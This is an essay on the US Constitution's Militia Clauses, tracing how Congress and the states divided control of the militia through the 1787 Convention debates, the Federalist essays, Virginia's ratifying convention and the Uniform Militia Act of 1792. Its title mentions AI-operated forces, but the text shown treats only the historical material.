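# State-appointed militia officers under federal training rules, and whether AI-operated forces could be divided the same way

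## What the Militia Clauses give to Congress, the president and the states

The United States militia is a part-time military force of citizens, distinct from the full-time army. Its organized part today is the National Guard, whose members may serve either their state or the federal government. Two provisions of the Constitution, known as the Militia Clauses, divide control of the militia. Congress writes the rules for organizing, equipping and drilling it. The states appoint its officers and train it by those rules. The president commands it only while it is in federal service. "Split command" here means an arrangement in which one government writes the rules for a force and another appoints its officers and trains it.

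The framers divided control of the army differently, giving the states no part in it. Congress raises the army, pays for it (with no appropriation for longer than two years) and makes its rules. The president commands it and, with the Senate's consent, appoints its officers.

### The text

Both Militia Clauses are in Article I, section 8, which lists Congress's powers. Clause 15 lets Congress provide for calling forth the militia to "execute the Laws of the Union ..." (National Archives transcript).

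Clause 16 lets Congress provide for "organizing, arming, and disciplining, the Militia" and for "governing" militiamen, but only those "employed in the Service of the United States". The states keep the "Appointment of the Officers" and the power to train the militia, which they must do "according to the discipline prescribed by Congress".

Article II makes the president commander in chief of the army and navy, and of the state militias "when called into the actual Service of the United States".

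Under clause 16, Congress may organize, arm and discipline the whole militia at any time, but it may govern only the members who are serving the United States.

### What the words mean

The law professor Robert Leider argues in *Deciphering the "Armed Forces of the United States"* (2023) that in 1787 armies and militias differed in the kind of service their members gave. Army soldiers were professionals, and in Britain they usually enlisted for life. Militiamen were civilians with other occupations who owed military service part-time or in an emergency. Many readers instead take "army" to mean federal troops and "militia" to mean state troops, and Chief Justice Warren Burger once called the militias "state armies".

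Leider's best evidence is structural. Article I, section 10 forbids the states to keep "Troops" in peacetime without Congress's consent, yet clause 16 presupposes that each state has a militia with officers to appoint. If a militia were simply a state's army, the two provisions would conflict. Congress also organized a militia for the District of Columbia in 1803, although the District belongs to no state. The argument is strong on what a militia is, but it does not settle how much control over the militia each government was supposed to have.

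"Militia" could also mean either every able-bodied man liable to serve or only the companies that enrolled and drilled. The Heritage Foundation's *The Militia Organization Clause* points out that the framers left Congress to decide who would enroll and how often they would train.

Rufus King of Massachusetts, who sat on the committee that drafted clause 16, told the Convention on 23 August 1787 what the committee had meant by the three verbs in the first part of the clause. According to the record of that day, reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 16*, King said that organizing meant fixing the proportion of officers to men, and arming meant specifying the kind, size and caliber of weapons. Disciplining meant prescribing "the manual exercise evolutions &c.", i.e. the drill for handling a musket and the maneuvers by which troops change formation.

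Discipline in this sense could be set out in a manual, and the Continental Congress adopted one in 1779, the *Regulations for the Order and Discipline of the Troops of the United States*, which Daus (2021) cites in *The Militia Clauses and the Original War Powers*. The Prussian-born officer Friedrich von Steuben wrote it, and it had chapters on marching in line and on the different beats of the drum. People already disagreed in 1787 about whether discipline also included penalties for men who refused to drill, and the dispute has come back in modern litigation over the National Guard.

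Training is the act of putting the prescribed discipline into practice: assembling the men, teaching them the motions and correcting them.

Governing means commanding militia members and subjecting them to military law and punishment. Eighteenth-century citizens found this the most alarming power on the list, because military law meant trial by officers instead of by a jury. Regular soldiers were subject to it at all times, but Leider recounts that militiamen in England were subject to it only when training or when the government had assembled the force for service. The Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1791, preserves a similar distinction by removing the right to a grand jury from militiamen only "when in actual service in time of War or public danger".

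Calling forth a militia unit, now known as federalizing it, moves the unit into federal service. Heritage Foundation's *The Calling Forth the Militia Clause* defines calling forth as a power to summon all or part of the able-bodied civilian population for emergency military purposes. In Daus's reading, Congress sets the conditions for a summons and the president issues it. The president's role rests partly on inference, since neither clause 15 nor Article II names the official who issues the summons. Congress passed a statute in 1792 authorizing the president to do so.

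Daus also argues that the three permitted purposes limit where the militia can be used. An insurrection can happen only where the federal government rules, federal law as the framers knew it stopped at the border, and repelling an invasion does not include launching one. A president who wanted to fight abroad would therefore have to ask Congress for an army.

### Who holds each function

The table shows how the Militia Clauses divided authority in 1787, based on the text and on Leider's and Daus's readings of it. Later statutes changed much of this division in practice. "Outside federal service" is the militia's ordinary peacetime condition, though a state may also use its militia in a local emergency.

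| Function | Outside federal service | In federal service |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Congress; a state may add rules that do not conflict with federal law | Congress |
| Training | The state, according to the discipline Congress prescribes | No separate provision; the unit is under the president's command |
| Choosing officers | The state | The state |
| Activating units | The state, for its own needs | The president, under conditions set by Congress, for the three purposes in clause 15 |
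| Commanding units | The state | The president |
| Punishing members | The state, under its own militia law | Federal authorities, under military law enacted by Congress |

Some of the states' powers in the middle column are more secure than others. A state could make its own militia law, for instance by arming its men if Congress failed to, but a valid federal militia law would almost always override it. According to Leider (2020), in *Federalism and the Military Power of the United States*, the federal government could not itself commission the militia's officers or conduct its training. Leider thinks these are "probably" the only two powers that lay beyond Congress's reach.

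The states' power to appoint militia officers has no exception for wartime. A captain commissioned by Virginia remained Virginia's appointee after the president called the company into federal service, though he now took orders from the president.

Clause 16 leaves both the training of the militia and the appointment of its officers to the states, though simplified accounts often assign the training to Congress. Congress could decide what every militiaman in the country should learn, but it had no instructors of its own to send. The officer who drilled a company on muster day held a state commission and was supposed to follow a federal manual.

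This made the federal government dependent on the states in a way it never was with the army. Daus observes that federal officials would need the cooperation of state officials to field a militia that could fight. On paper, Congress could still order the states to train their militias to a standard. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress generally may not order state officials to carry out a federal program, but Leider counts the militia as one of only three exceptions written into the Constitution. However, clause 16 names no penalty for a state that trains its militia badly or not at all.

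The combination also produced two chains of command within one national defense. The president appointed regular officers with the Senate's consent, while each state appointed its own militia officers. The president headed both chains only after calling the militia into service.

Scholars disagree about whether the resulting militia was fundamentally a state force or a national one. David Yassky, a legal scholar whose view Leider disputes, stresses that the states chose every officer, ran the training and governed the militia except during a federal call. Leider stresses that Congress dictated structure, weapons and drill, and describes the states' duties as mainly "ministerial", meaning that they carried out policy made elsewhere. On Leider's account, a militiaman who moved from New York to Pennsylvania automatically left one state's militia and joined the other's, because both were parts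 of a single militia of the United States. The two scholars consider much the same functions but differ over which matter most. That depends on whether whoever writes the manual or whoever picks the captain has more influence over what a company does, which the constitutional text cannot settle.

### English and colonial precedents

The framers inherited from England the idea of a force with national rules and local management. English law had required free men to own weapons and answer a call to arms since at least the Assize of Arms of 1181, and the Statute of Winchester restated the duty in 1285. By the eighteenth century, national law fixed who was liable to serve, how much they trained, what weapons they needed and when the government could call them out. County officers ran the force in peacetime, and the national government controlled it in war. The legal historian F. W. Maitland called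 it "a national force, organized by counties". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Militia Organization Clause* adapts the phrase to America, where the militia was to be a national force organized by the states.

Congress cannot take the appointment of militia officers from the states without a constitutional amendment, whereas Parliament could rearrange the counties' share of the work by ordinary statute.

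English practice also fell well short of English law. Only the organized companies, at first called trained bands, received real instruction, seldom more than a week or two a year, and the rest of the militia hardly trained at all. Men chosen by lot could pay a substitute to go instead.

Settlers brought the system to North America, where early colonies lacked the money and men for professional soldiers. Every colony except Quaker Pennsylvania at first required able-bodied men to arm themselves and drill. They drilled more when they were more afraid. Massachusetts companies trained weekly when the settlement was new and precarious, but a generation later, Leider notes, they met four times a year. North Carolina's militia went inactive for 25 years.

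### The war and the Articles of Confederation

During the Revolutionary War, the thirteen separately managed militias could supply men quickly when the regular Continental Army ran short, and they won some engagements. But colonial law usually rotated militiamen home after about three months, so many left almost as soon as they had arrived. A historian quoted in the Heritage Foundation essay wrote that state units "were too different from each other to be interchangeable". Their officers also quarreled over relative rank and the right to command. At the Convention, General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina recalled a wartime case in which "dissimilarity" among the state militias had done serious harm, and concluded that uniformity was essential.

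The Articles of Confederation, the first national constitution, took effect in 1781. Article VI required every state to "always keep up a well regulated and disciplined militia" and to hold field guns, tents and ammunition ready in public stores. Congress had no power to define "well regulated and disciplined", so each state set its own standard and judged its own compliance.

The Articles of Confederation contained a form of split command for troops that the states raised for the common defense, as opposed to the militia at home. Congress decided how many men it needed and assigned each state a quota in proportion to its white population. The state legislature then raised, clothed and armed the men at the expense of the United States. Under Article VII, the state also appointed, or decided how to appoint, every officer up to and including colonel. Congress chose the officers above that rank,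 made the rules for the force and directed its operations.

The framers of 1787 kept the idea of dividing control between Congress and the states, but applied it to the militia instead of the army. The new army became wholly federal, and the states no longer chose its regimental officers. Congress gained the power, which it had lacked under the Articles, to prescribe the militia's organization, arms and drill while the men were still at home. The states continued to appoint militia officers at every rank, including generals.

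Some change was plainly needed by then. The states had largely neglected their duty under Article VI. When indebted Massachusetts farmers rose against the state's courts and taxes in Shays's Rebellion in 1786, the federal government could not field a force. Many Massachusetts militiamen joined the rebels before state authorities suppressed the rising with other militia.

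## How the split was made and defended, 1787 to 1788

The Militia Clauses began as a plan that gave the states no share of control. Leider traces them to Charles Pinckney of South Carolina, who proposed that Congress have the "exclusive Right" to set the militia's government and discipline and to order any state's militia anywhere in the country. The Convention worked out the states' share in two debates, on 18 and 23 August 1787. *Records of the Federal Convention* includes notes on both days' motions, speeches and votes by James Madison, who was also a leading speaker for federal control. Eleven state delegations were voting, each with one vote.

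### Dividing the men or dividing the functions

George Mason of Virginia opened the first debate by proposing that Congress make laws for "the regulation and discipline" of the militia and that the states appoint its officers, which was close to the final arrangement. Mason wanted the same rules in every state. According to the Heritage Foundation, he also hoped that a better-regulated militia would keep the federal government from raising a standing army, a professional army maintained in peacetime.

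Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought this took too much from the states, whose importance would "pine away to nothing" without a militia. He proposed that every militiaman have the same arms and drill, but that other federal rules apply only in federal service. Congress could regulate a state's militia at home only if the state neglected to do so. Ellsworth doubted that a distant government could reach into every district or adapt to local habits. He said a fine of three or four shillings would get more obedience in New England than forty lashes in some other places.

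Two delegates proposed limiting the share of the militia that Congress could regulate at one time. John Dickinson of Delaware suggested a quarter, rotating until every man had been trained under federal discipline. Mason, who feared that his first proposal would create "insuperable objections" to the Constitution, withdrew it and moved that Congress regulate no more than a tenth of the militia in any one year, with the states still appointing the officers. Under either scheme, most militiamen would have remained under their own state's rules while the rest followed Congress's. Ellsworth replied that a small, select militia was impracticable, and that if it did work, the rest of the militia would fall into ruin. General Pinckney (Charles Pinckney's cousin) called a force partly under one government and partly under the other "an incurable evil", and revived Mason's original motion.

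Madison objected to dividing power over the militia because he thought it naturally belonged to whichever government had charge of the public defense and did not seem divisible between two authorities. He argued that only the national government would see the whole danger, while each state would see just its own part and hesitate to exert itself without confidence that the others were doing the same. John Langdon of New Hampshire saw no more reason to fear the federal government than the states, but was "more apprehensive of the confusion of the different authorities" than of either. His objection would hold even if both governments were competent and well-meaning.

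Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected that the states would need their militias to resist invasion, put down insurrections and enforce their own laws. They had given Congress a power to tax, he noted, but had kept one for themselves. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts said that if the Convention took the militia from the states, its plan would carry as black a mark as Cain's. Mason accepted part of Sherman's point and added an exception for the part of the militia the states needed for their own use. Charles Pinckney supported federal control but had "scanty faith" in any militia and wanted a real army as well.

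George Read of Delaware doubted that the states should appoint militia officers at all. Some states let the legislature elect them and others let the people do it, and Read wanted at least to require appointment by governors. The Convention never adopted his requirement, so each state remained free to choose its own method.

The delegates voted eight to two, with Maryland divided, to send both Mason's one-tenth version and his original proposal to a committee with a member from each state.

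### The committee's clause

The committee dropped the one-tenth limit. Its draft, which the Convention took up on 23 August, applied to the whole militia and divided the functions between Congress and the states in nearly the words of the final clause 16. Sherman wanted to strike out the words reserving training to the states, arguing that the states would keep that authority anyway unless they gave it up. Ellsworth was unsure. He said the same reasoning would justify striking out the appointment of officers, and that the word "discipline" was "of vast extent" and might come to cover every power over the militia. Rufus King explained that by "discipline" the committee had meant drill and maneuvers, and Sherman withdrew his motion.

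King's explanation settled Sherman's doubt but alarmed Gerry, who said that such a power was "making the States drill-sergeants". A drill sergeant teaches movements someone else has chosen. Leider thinks the comparison exaggerates a little but conveys how much control the states were giving up. Gerry would as soon have let the citizens of Massachusetts be disarmed as let the state lose command of them.

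Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey proposed leaving more power to the states. Congress would establish a general system of discipline, but would organize, arm and govern only the militiamen in federal service, and the states would keep all authority not given to the federal government. His proposal lost, three votes to eight. Ellsworth and Sherman then proposed that Congress establish "an uniformity of arms, exercise & organization" and provide for governing the militia in federal service. Madison noted that they wanted the federal government to set the plan and the states to carry it out. Only Connecticut voted for their proposal, and ten states voted against it.

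This lopsided defeat is puzzling at first, because Madison's description would also fit the clause that passed. The main difference is that Ellsworth and Sherman's version left out the power to make laws for "disciplining" the militia. General Pinckney said he preferred the committee's clause and understood it to extend to "fines &c". Other delegates may have voted the same way because they too wanted Congress to be able to do more than prescribe drills, but few explained their votes.

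In debating this motion, delegates also made the day's main arguments about whom to trust. Langdon said that both governments belonged to him as one of the people, so moving a power between them was like taking it out of his left hand and putting it into his right, which could use it better. Gerry thought it was more like moving the power from the right hand to the left, and asked whether liberty would be as safe with eighty or a hundred men from the whole continent as with two or three hundred from a single state.

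Madison's case rested on incentives. He said the states had neglected their militias and, acting separately, would fail to discipline them just as they had failed to pay the money Congress requisitioned. He expected closer union to make this worse, because each state would rely less on its own preparations. He compared the states to counties, arguing that a state's militia would have been in even worse condition if each county had been left to look after its own. Luther Martin of Maryland predicted the opposite, that the federal government would attend to the militia less than the states did.

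Governor Edmund Randolph of Virginia agreed with Madison that the states neglected their militias, and said legislators "courted popularity too much" to enforce discipline. He saw no danger in federal power over the militia, because abusing it would require the militia to "commit suicide on themselves." He added that letting the states appoint the officers protected the people against every fear that could produce complaint. On this account, the states' appointment power served mainly to reassure people. Randolph did not say in August 1787 that state-appointed officers would resist anyone, although he came closer to that claim in 1788.

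The Convention then approved the first part of the clause, which set out Congress's powers, by nine votes to two. Madison tried once more to enlarge the federal share by limiting the states to appointing officers "under the rank of General officers". The Articles of Confederation had drawn the same line for troops that states raised for the common defense. Sherman called this "absolutely inadmissible", since generals were the most influential officers. Gerry suggested sarcastically that the delegates might as well abolish the state governments and have an executive for life, and warned that pushing the experiment too far could end in civil war. Madison answered that disunion was the greatest danger to the country, and that a good militia would prevent large standing armies, which were the greatest danger to liberty. His motion lost, three votes to eight.

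The delegates then approved state appointment of all the officers without dissent, and state training by seven votes to four. Later that day, on a motion by Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, they agreed without dissent to the wording of the power to call forth the militia.

| Question | Result | States in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Send Mason's two proposals to a committee (18 August) | Carried 8–2, one divided | Connecticut, New Jersey; Maryland divided |
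| Take up Dayton's version instead (23 August) | Lost 3–8 | New Jersey, Maryland, Georgia |
| Take up the Ellsworth–Sherman plan instead | Lost 1–10 | Connecticut |
| Congress to organize, arm and discipline the militia, and govern those in federal service | Carried 9–2 | Connecticut, Maryland |
| Federal appointment of generals | Lost 3–8 | New Hampshire, South Carolina, Georgia |
| State appointment of officers | Carried without dissent | None |
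| State training to the federal discipline | Carried 7–4 | Delaware, Virginia, South Carolina, Georgia |

The count on federal generals is uncertain. According to an editor's note to Madison in *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, the Convention's printed Journal has Georgia voting against them, which would make the result two to nine.

Once Madison's amendment had failed, nobody opposed reserving the appointment of officers to the states, but four delegations voted against reserving training to them. Madison recorded no speech explaining those four votes. The delegations may have wanted Congress to conduct the training itself, or they may have agreed with Sherman that the words about training were unnecessary.

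### King and Madison on penalties

The delegates adopted the word "disciplining" without agreeing on what it covered. After King first explained the committee's terms, Madison remarked that arming, in King's sense, did not include supplying weapons, and that disciplining did not include penalties or courts-martial for enforcing them. King corrected him on both points. He said Congress could decide whether militiamen bought their own weapons or got them from the states or the national treasury, and that laws for disciplining "must involve penalties" and everything necessary for enforcing them.

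King made the practical argument that a law requiring men to drill achieves little if nobody can punish those who stay at home. Madison's reading fits the structure of the clause better. Congress may govern only the militiamen in federal service, and that limit would mean little if "disciplining" already let Congress court-martial the others. A position between the two is also possible. General Pinckney spoke only of fines, and a fine for missing a muster is far milder than a military trial.

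Madison's narrower reading is odd, because he wanted more federal power than almost anyone else at the Convention. He may have been trying to calm Gerry, or complaining that the clause was too weak, but he recorded no motive in his notes. The Convention did not vote on the question. The dispute came up again within a year, when the Constitution's opponents adopted something close to King's reading to attack the clause.

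### Federalist 29 and 46

The Constitution needed approval from conventions in nine states. Its supporters, the Federalists, had to answer the charge that it put both the army and the militia under federal control. In *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays supporting ratification, Alexander Hamilton and Madison both pointed out that the states would appoint the militia's officers.

In Federalist 29, published in January 1788, Hamilton asked what anyone had to fear from a federal power to regulate the militia, and to command it when necessary, while the states had the "sole and exclusive appointment of the officers". He was certain this would always give the states "a preponderating influence over the militia". He was assuming that appointing the officers gives more control than writing the regulations. Gerry had concluded from the same division in August 1787 that whoever wrote the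 regulations would be in charge. Neither man offered evidence, and each man's judgment suited his politics.

In the same essay, Hamilton also argued against training the whole militia. He estimated that the labor lost to drill would cost the country nearly as much each year as the civil governments of all the states.

In Federalist 46, Madison imagined a worst case in which the federal government had raised the largest army the country could support and the army was entirely devoted to that government. He argued that this army would still face a far more numerous militia of armed citizens, "officered by men chosen from among themselves" and directed by state governments that the people trusted.

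Leider counts three places in the essay where Madison relies on this kind of leadership, and stresses that Madison thought armed citizens also needed state governments, which would give them a way to form a common purpose and officers attached both to those governments and to the men. Madison believed that if the peoples of Europe had arms, local governments and officers like these, they would soon overturn every tyranny there. He also expected the states to act together, since federal encroachment would alarm all of them.

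Leider finds it ironic that Madison made this argument. If his August motion had passed, the militia generals in Federalist 46 would have been appointed by the federal government they were supposed to resist. This suggests that Madison was defending a safeguard the Convention had forced on him, though it does not refute the essay. Leider describes the whole division of military power as largely a concession to moderates and to the Antifederalists, who opposed the Constitution. In his account, many leading Federalists thought elections and the separation of powers were enough to prevent misuse of the army.

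### Neglect, overuse and punishment

Virginia's ratifying convention met in June 1788. According to History News Network, eight states had ratified by then, and it was unclear where a ninth would come from if Virginia refused. Madison led the supporters of the Constitution. Mason, who had refused to sign it, and Patrick Henry, a former governor, led the opponents.

On 5 June Patrick Henry, in *Virginia Ratifying Convention*, attacked the safeguard that Hamilton and Madison had relied on. He called a power to appoint officers over men who were "not disciplined or armed" "ridiculous". Congress might not use its power to arm and discipline the militia, and in Henry's reading the states could not do so themselves. The "pretended little remains of power" left to the states would then, he argued, be worthless. This is a strong objection because it applies even if the officers are loyal to their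 states.

On 14 June, Mason argued more fully that Congress might neglect the militia. In The Founders' Constitution's *Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention*, he described "a line of division" between the state and federal governments. The states could train their men only by the discipline that Congress prescribed, "if they should think proper to prescribe any". He feared that Congress would let the militia decay "in order to have a pretence of establishing a standing army".

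The Founders' Constitution prints a longer extract from the day's debate, in which Mason cited a precedent. He said that about forty years earlier a governor of Pennsylvania had advised the British Parliament to disarm the colonists. The governor had recommended weakening the militia gradually through neglect instead of disarming them openly.

Mason also feared overuse. If Congress marched militiamen from one end of the continent to the other and kept them under martial law, they would come to hate the service and ask for a standing army themselves. Luther Martin, in *Letters, no. 3*, insisted that the two fears were consistent, though he saw that readers might think otherwise, because the same powers would let a government wear the militia out or discard it, whichever suited its purposes.

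Martin told the people of Maryland in *Genuine Information* that citizens might not object to neglect of the militia and might even regard it as a favor, because it would free them from militia duty and leave them to their own business. William Grayson thought Congress was more likely to arm one part of the country and neglect another. He told the Virginia convention that England had an excellent militia law and thirty thousand select militiamen, while the militias of Scotland and Ireland were neglected.

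In his account of the Convention, Martin claimed that some delegates had openly said they wanted the states "at the mercy of the general government", and that they wanted the militia under federal power so that the states could not use it to obstruct federal measures. Madison's notes record no such speech on 18 or 23 August. Madison may have left remarks out, but Martin was writing to defeat the Constitution and had reason to present his opponents' motives in the worst light.

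The Federalists answered the objection about long marches by saying Congress would have no reason to order them. Madison thought it absurd to drag men across the continent if there were enough militiamen nearby, and said it would only bring general hatred on the government. Mason wanted to forbid Congress to send a state's militia beyond the neighboring state without the legislature's consent. Madison replied that under that rule Virginia could call on several neighbors, while states with a single neighbor could count on only one, so places such as Georgia and New Hampshire would become tempting targets. He thought giving the states a right to refuse would be worse and would "destroy the general government".

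Henry and Mason argued that Congress could inflict "ignominious" penalties on militiamen in the name of discipline. Mason told the convention he firmly believed that the federal powers over the militia included "the power of annexing punishments". He had been a delegate in Philadelphia, where King had said much the same in support of the clause.

Madison gave two answers. His legal answer was that Congress could govern only militiamen in actual federal service, so nobody else could come under martial law. His political answer, given in the debate of *Monday, June 16, 1788*, was that every state north of Maryland had a milder militia law than Virginia's, and the people of those states would not accept harsher penalties. If the federal government made any change, Madison said, "it will be in our favor". That reply seems to concede that Congress could change the penalties. He did not repeat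 in either answer his claim of August 1787 that "disciplining" did not extend to penalties.

### Did the states keep a concurrent power?

The Federalists' main reply to the fear that Congress would neglect the militias was that the states could then arm and discipline them. Madison told the Virginia convention that the power of arming was "concurrent, and not exclusive", meaning that both governments held it.

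Henry thought the text ruled out a concurrent power. The clause gave one list of powers to Congress and another to the states. If the states could share in Congress's list, he argued, Congress could share in theirs and appoint officers, which everyone agreed was absurd. He also asked whether Virginia's militia would now have two sets of arms and uniforms. If the Federalists believed in a concurrent power, he said, they should write it down, and he proposed an amendment barring Congress from arming or disciplining the militia until the states had refused or neglected to do so. Ellsworth had proposed something similar in August. Mason wanted only a declaration that the states could act if Congress neglected its duty, and said he would otherwise accept that part of the clause.

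George Nicholas, a supporter of the Constitution, had the best answer to Henry's argument. He argued that the Constitution used words of exclusion when it gave a power to Congress alone. It used no such words for arming the militia, so both governments had that power. Congress could not appoint officers because the clause expressly excepted that from its powers. The two lists of powers were therefore not symmetrical, although Henry had assumed they were. On the duplicate muskets, Nicholas said that Virginia could arm its men if Congress neglected to, but it would be absurd to arm them again after Congress had done so.

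Grayson pushed the objection further on 16 June. He could see no case in which a state could command its own militia, because Congress directed every use of it. If the states had an implied power, he said, the line between state and federal power was so unclear that it would cause disputes. John Marshall, who later became Chief Justice, replied that the states did not need implied powers, because each government drew its authority from the people. The states had commanded their militias before the Constitution, and he argued that they would continue to do so because nothing in it took that power away. He pointed out that Article I, section 10 lets a state engage in war when it has been invaded or is about to be, which makes sense only if the state can call out its own men.

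Marshall's argument is convincing on a state's right to use its militia at home. It does not settle how much a state may do once Congress has passed its own militia law, a question that reached the Supreme Court in 1820. A legal right to arm the militia also did not ensure that the men had guns. Henry reminded the convention that Virginia's Assembly had repeatedly passed laws to arm its men completely, and that many still had no gun.

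Several conventions asked for written guarantees. In New York, Melancton Smith's *Proposed Amendment, New York Ratifying Convention* would have limited Congress's power to prescribing "the mode of arming and disciplining" the militia. It would also have required the governor's consent to march a state's militia out of the state, and the legislature's consent to keep it out for more than six weeks. The opponents who lost the vote in Pennsylvania wanted to leave organizing, arming and disciplining the militia entirely to the states.

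Virginia ratified the Constitution and then asked for changes. Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates* records that George Wythe reported the proposed amendments for a committee on 27 June. According to the Heritage Foundation, the militia proposals from Virginia and North Carolina would have given the states an express concurrent power and let them set the penalties for breaches of militia discipline. None of these proposals passed. The Fifth Amendment later addressed part of the fear about military trial, but it did not settle whether Congress could fine a man for missing drill at home.

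### What the theory of appointment assumes

Leider finds two effects of state appointment in Hamilton's and Madison's essays. The first is preventive. Because national leaders do not choose militia officers, the officers feel no personal obligation to them, and the leaders' authority over the militia has to come from the legitimacy of their actions. The second is remedial. If the federal government became oppressive anyway, officers independent of it could lead the militia against it.

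The preventive effect assumes that an officer becomes attached to whoever appoints him. Randolph put this most plainly in the Virginia debate. He said federal officers were attached to the federal government "because they derive their appointment from it", and militia officers would be attached to their states for the same reason. He treated this as obvious and gave no example. Sherman and Gerry must have believed something similar when they fought hard to stop the federal government from appointing the generals.

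If Randolph was right that appointment creates loyalty, the regular army's officers would be loyal to the federal government. The Antifederalists then had good reason to fear them, and a separately appointed militia would be a useful counterweight. If appointment creates little loyalty, the army's officers are less of a threat, but the militia's officers also offer less protection. The Federalists wanted to claim that the danger was remote (Madison called it "extravagant") and that the protection was strong. Both claims can be true, but how officers are appointed cannot be the reason for both.

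An officer may also care less about gratitude than about who can dismiss him, promote him, pay him or put him on trial. The Constitution does not specify who may dismiss a militia officer. Leider presumes that the states had this power because they made the appointments, and he treats it as at least as important as the power to appoint, since an officer has most to fear from whoever can remove him. Federal service puts the officer under a federal commander and federal military law, which further weakens the states' hold on him just when a federal leader could misuse the officer's company.

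The theory is also vague about whom the officer is loyal to. Hamilton wrote of the influence of the states, while Madison imagined officers chosen from among the militiamen themselves. States chose their officers in different ways, as Read had told the Convention. An elected captain might side with his neighbors against the governor. The Massachusetts militiamen who joined Shays's Rebellion had already shown that local ties could work against a state government. The rebellion is better evidence about the men than about their officers, but it gave the delegates some reason to doubt that men loyal to their neighbors would also be loyal to the law.

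The remedial effect depends on many more conditions. The militia must have weapons and training, as Henry argued. The states must be able to prepare without provoking the conflict they fear, which Martin thought impossible. He argued that a state's first attempt to ready its militia against the federal government would count as rebellion or treason, and Congress "would instantly march their troops into the State". Several states must act together, as Madison assumed they would. Someone must also judge correctly whether the federal government has become oppressive or has merely passed a law that one state dislikes.

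The Constitution provides no procedure for making that judgment. Madison had told the Virginia convention that a state must not be able to refuse its militia to the federal government, so he cannot have meant the officers to provide a legal veto. Leider agrees with the law professor Akhil Amar that armed resistance was for when ordinary legal institutions had already broken down. This limit makes the theory more coherent, but it also means nobody could use armed resistance in an ordinary dispute between a governor and a president.

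Leider thinks the preventive effect was the main value of the militia system, and it does hold up better against some of the objections. An officer who owes nothing to the president may hesitate over an unlawful order even if his men are badly armed. Henry's objection still limits the value of that hesitation, because if Congress let the militia decay and relied on the army, the president would have little need of the militia's officers and their loyalty would hardly matter.

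## Federal drill rules that no one enforced, 1790 to 1861

Patrick Henry had warned in 1788 that Congress might leave the militia unarmed and untrained. In January 1790, Henry Knox, the secretary of war, sent the new Congress its first militia plan, *Organization of the Militia*, which aimed to arm and train the militia. He wanted the federal government to pay for up to a month of camp each year for the country's youngest militiamen, under officers chosen by the states.

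### Knox's plan and what Congress removed

Knox thought it impractical to drill every man at once, so he proposed dividing men between 18 and 60 by age. Those aged 18 to 20 would form an "advanced corps" and camp for thirty days in each of their first two years and ten days in the third. Their training would start with posture and musket handling and end with mock battles. At 21 they would move into a "main corps" that drilled four days a year, and at 46 into a "reserved corps" that met twice a year to have its weapons inspected. Because men would enter the main corps already trained, after some decades most of the militia would have been through the camps.

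Knox estimated the whole militia at 325,000 men and the advanced corps at 32,500, or one-tenth of the total, the same share George Mason had once proposed to put under federal rules. The United States would supply muskets, uniforms, food and tents, and would pay the officers but not the young men. Knox put the cost at $384,440 a year for 30,000 men, a little more than an eighth of a dollar per inhabitant.

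Knox also provided for enforcement. Fines and imprisonment would keep order in the camps, and a young man would need a certificate of service before he could exercise the rights of a citizen. Knox wrote that "no energetic national militia can be established" unless the laws were "rigidly enforced". He was much less worried about state appointment of officers. He thought some methods of choosing officers were better than others, but none was bad enough to justify giving up the plan.

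Barker (1992), in *Congress and Early Federalist Military Policy*, traces how Congress dismantled Knox's plan. Tradesmen did not want to lose their apprentices to a camp, and Quakers objected to military service on grounds of conscience. The plan was also expensive for a government still working out how to pay its debts. Knox wrote in his covering letter that the government needed "a strong corrective arm", a phrase likely to alarm anyone who feared soldiers. General Benjamin Lincoln told him that the plan would produce the strongest militia in the world but that the people of Massachusetts would never adopt it. The historian Richard Kohn suspects that the administration deliberately asked for too much so that something useful would survive the bargaining, but Barker finds that unlikely.

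When the House debated a reduced bill in December 1790, members spent much of their time on who should be exempt, but they also disagreed about enforcement. Roger Sherman attacked the proposed federal fines as a poll tax that ignored the Constitution's rules for such taxes. Timothy Bloodworth of North Carolina said that the same fine would be heavy in one part of the country and light in another. Elias Boudinot of New Jersey wanted the president to appoint the inspectors who would report on each state's militia, because the president had no other way to learn its condition. Sherman saw no good reason to distrust inspectors appointed by the states, and the House agreed, so the states' own officers would report on the states' training.

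The bill then sat in committee for most of a year. In November 1791 a confederation of Native American nations destroyed General Arthur St. Clair's army in the Northwest Territory, and only about 500 of his 1,400 men escaped unharmed. Many of the troops were poorly trained militia. Congress then began to seriously consider the militia bill, along with a bill to enlarge the regular army.

*On the Militia Bill*, a newspaper report of the House debate of 21 February 1792, records one of the last large cuts to the bill. The draft let the president arrange the militia into regiments and brigades, but the House gave that power to the state legislatures. John Page of Virginia had argued that fifteen separate authorities would never agree on a uniform plan. Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut defended a rule that all muskets have the same bore as "one of the very few good regulations left in the bill".

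### The Uniform Militia Act

President Washington signed *An Act more effectually to provide for the National Defence*, usually known as the Uniform Militia Act, on 8 May 1792. It remained the basic federal militia law until 1903.

The Uniform Militia Act of 1792 applied to every free, able-bodied white male citizen from 18 to 44. The captain of the local company had to enroll each man living within its bounds and send a sergeant or corporal to notify him. The man then had six months to get a musket, a bayonet, two spare flints, a knapsack and 24 cartridges, or else a rifle with powder and 20 balls. Creditors and tax collectors could not seize these weapons.

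Congress exempted its own members, federal officials, mail-coach drivers, sailors and several other groups. It also exempted anyone whom a state exempted, then or later, so each state could end universal enrollment within its borders.

The Act set a company at 64 privates, a battalion at five companies, a regiment at two battalions and a brigade at four regiments, but states had to follow this pattern only "if the same be convenient". The states appointed all the officers, from ensigns to major generals.

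Congress adopted Steuben's manual of 1779 as the militia's rules of discipline. The commanding officer had to train his men by it at every muster, except where "unavoidable circumstances" made deviations necessary. The House had considered requiring four musters a year for artillery, cavalry and light infantry and two for everyone else, but the final text set no minimum and let the states decide how often to train. A company that met once a year or not at all could not learn Steuben's maneuvers, even if its captain followed the manual faithfully.

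The Act provided no penalty or trial for anyone who broke it, whether a man who bought no musket, a captain who enrolled nobody, or a state adjutant general who sent no report. The federal government also could not withhold money from the states, because it was not giving them any. The only expense it accepted was the care of men wounded in federal service. An earlier draft had evidently penalized men who came without arms, since the House voted in February to excuse those too poor to buy them. Congress removed both the penalty and the exemption before passing the Act.

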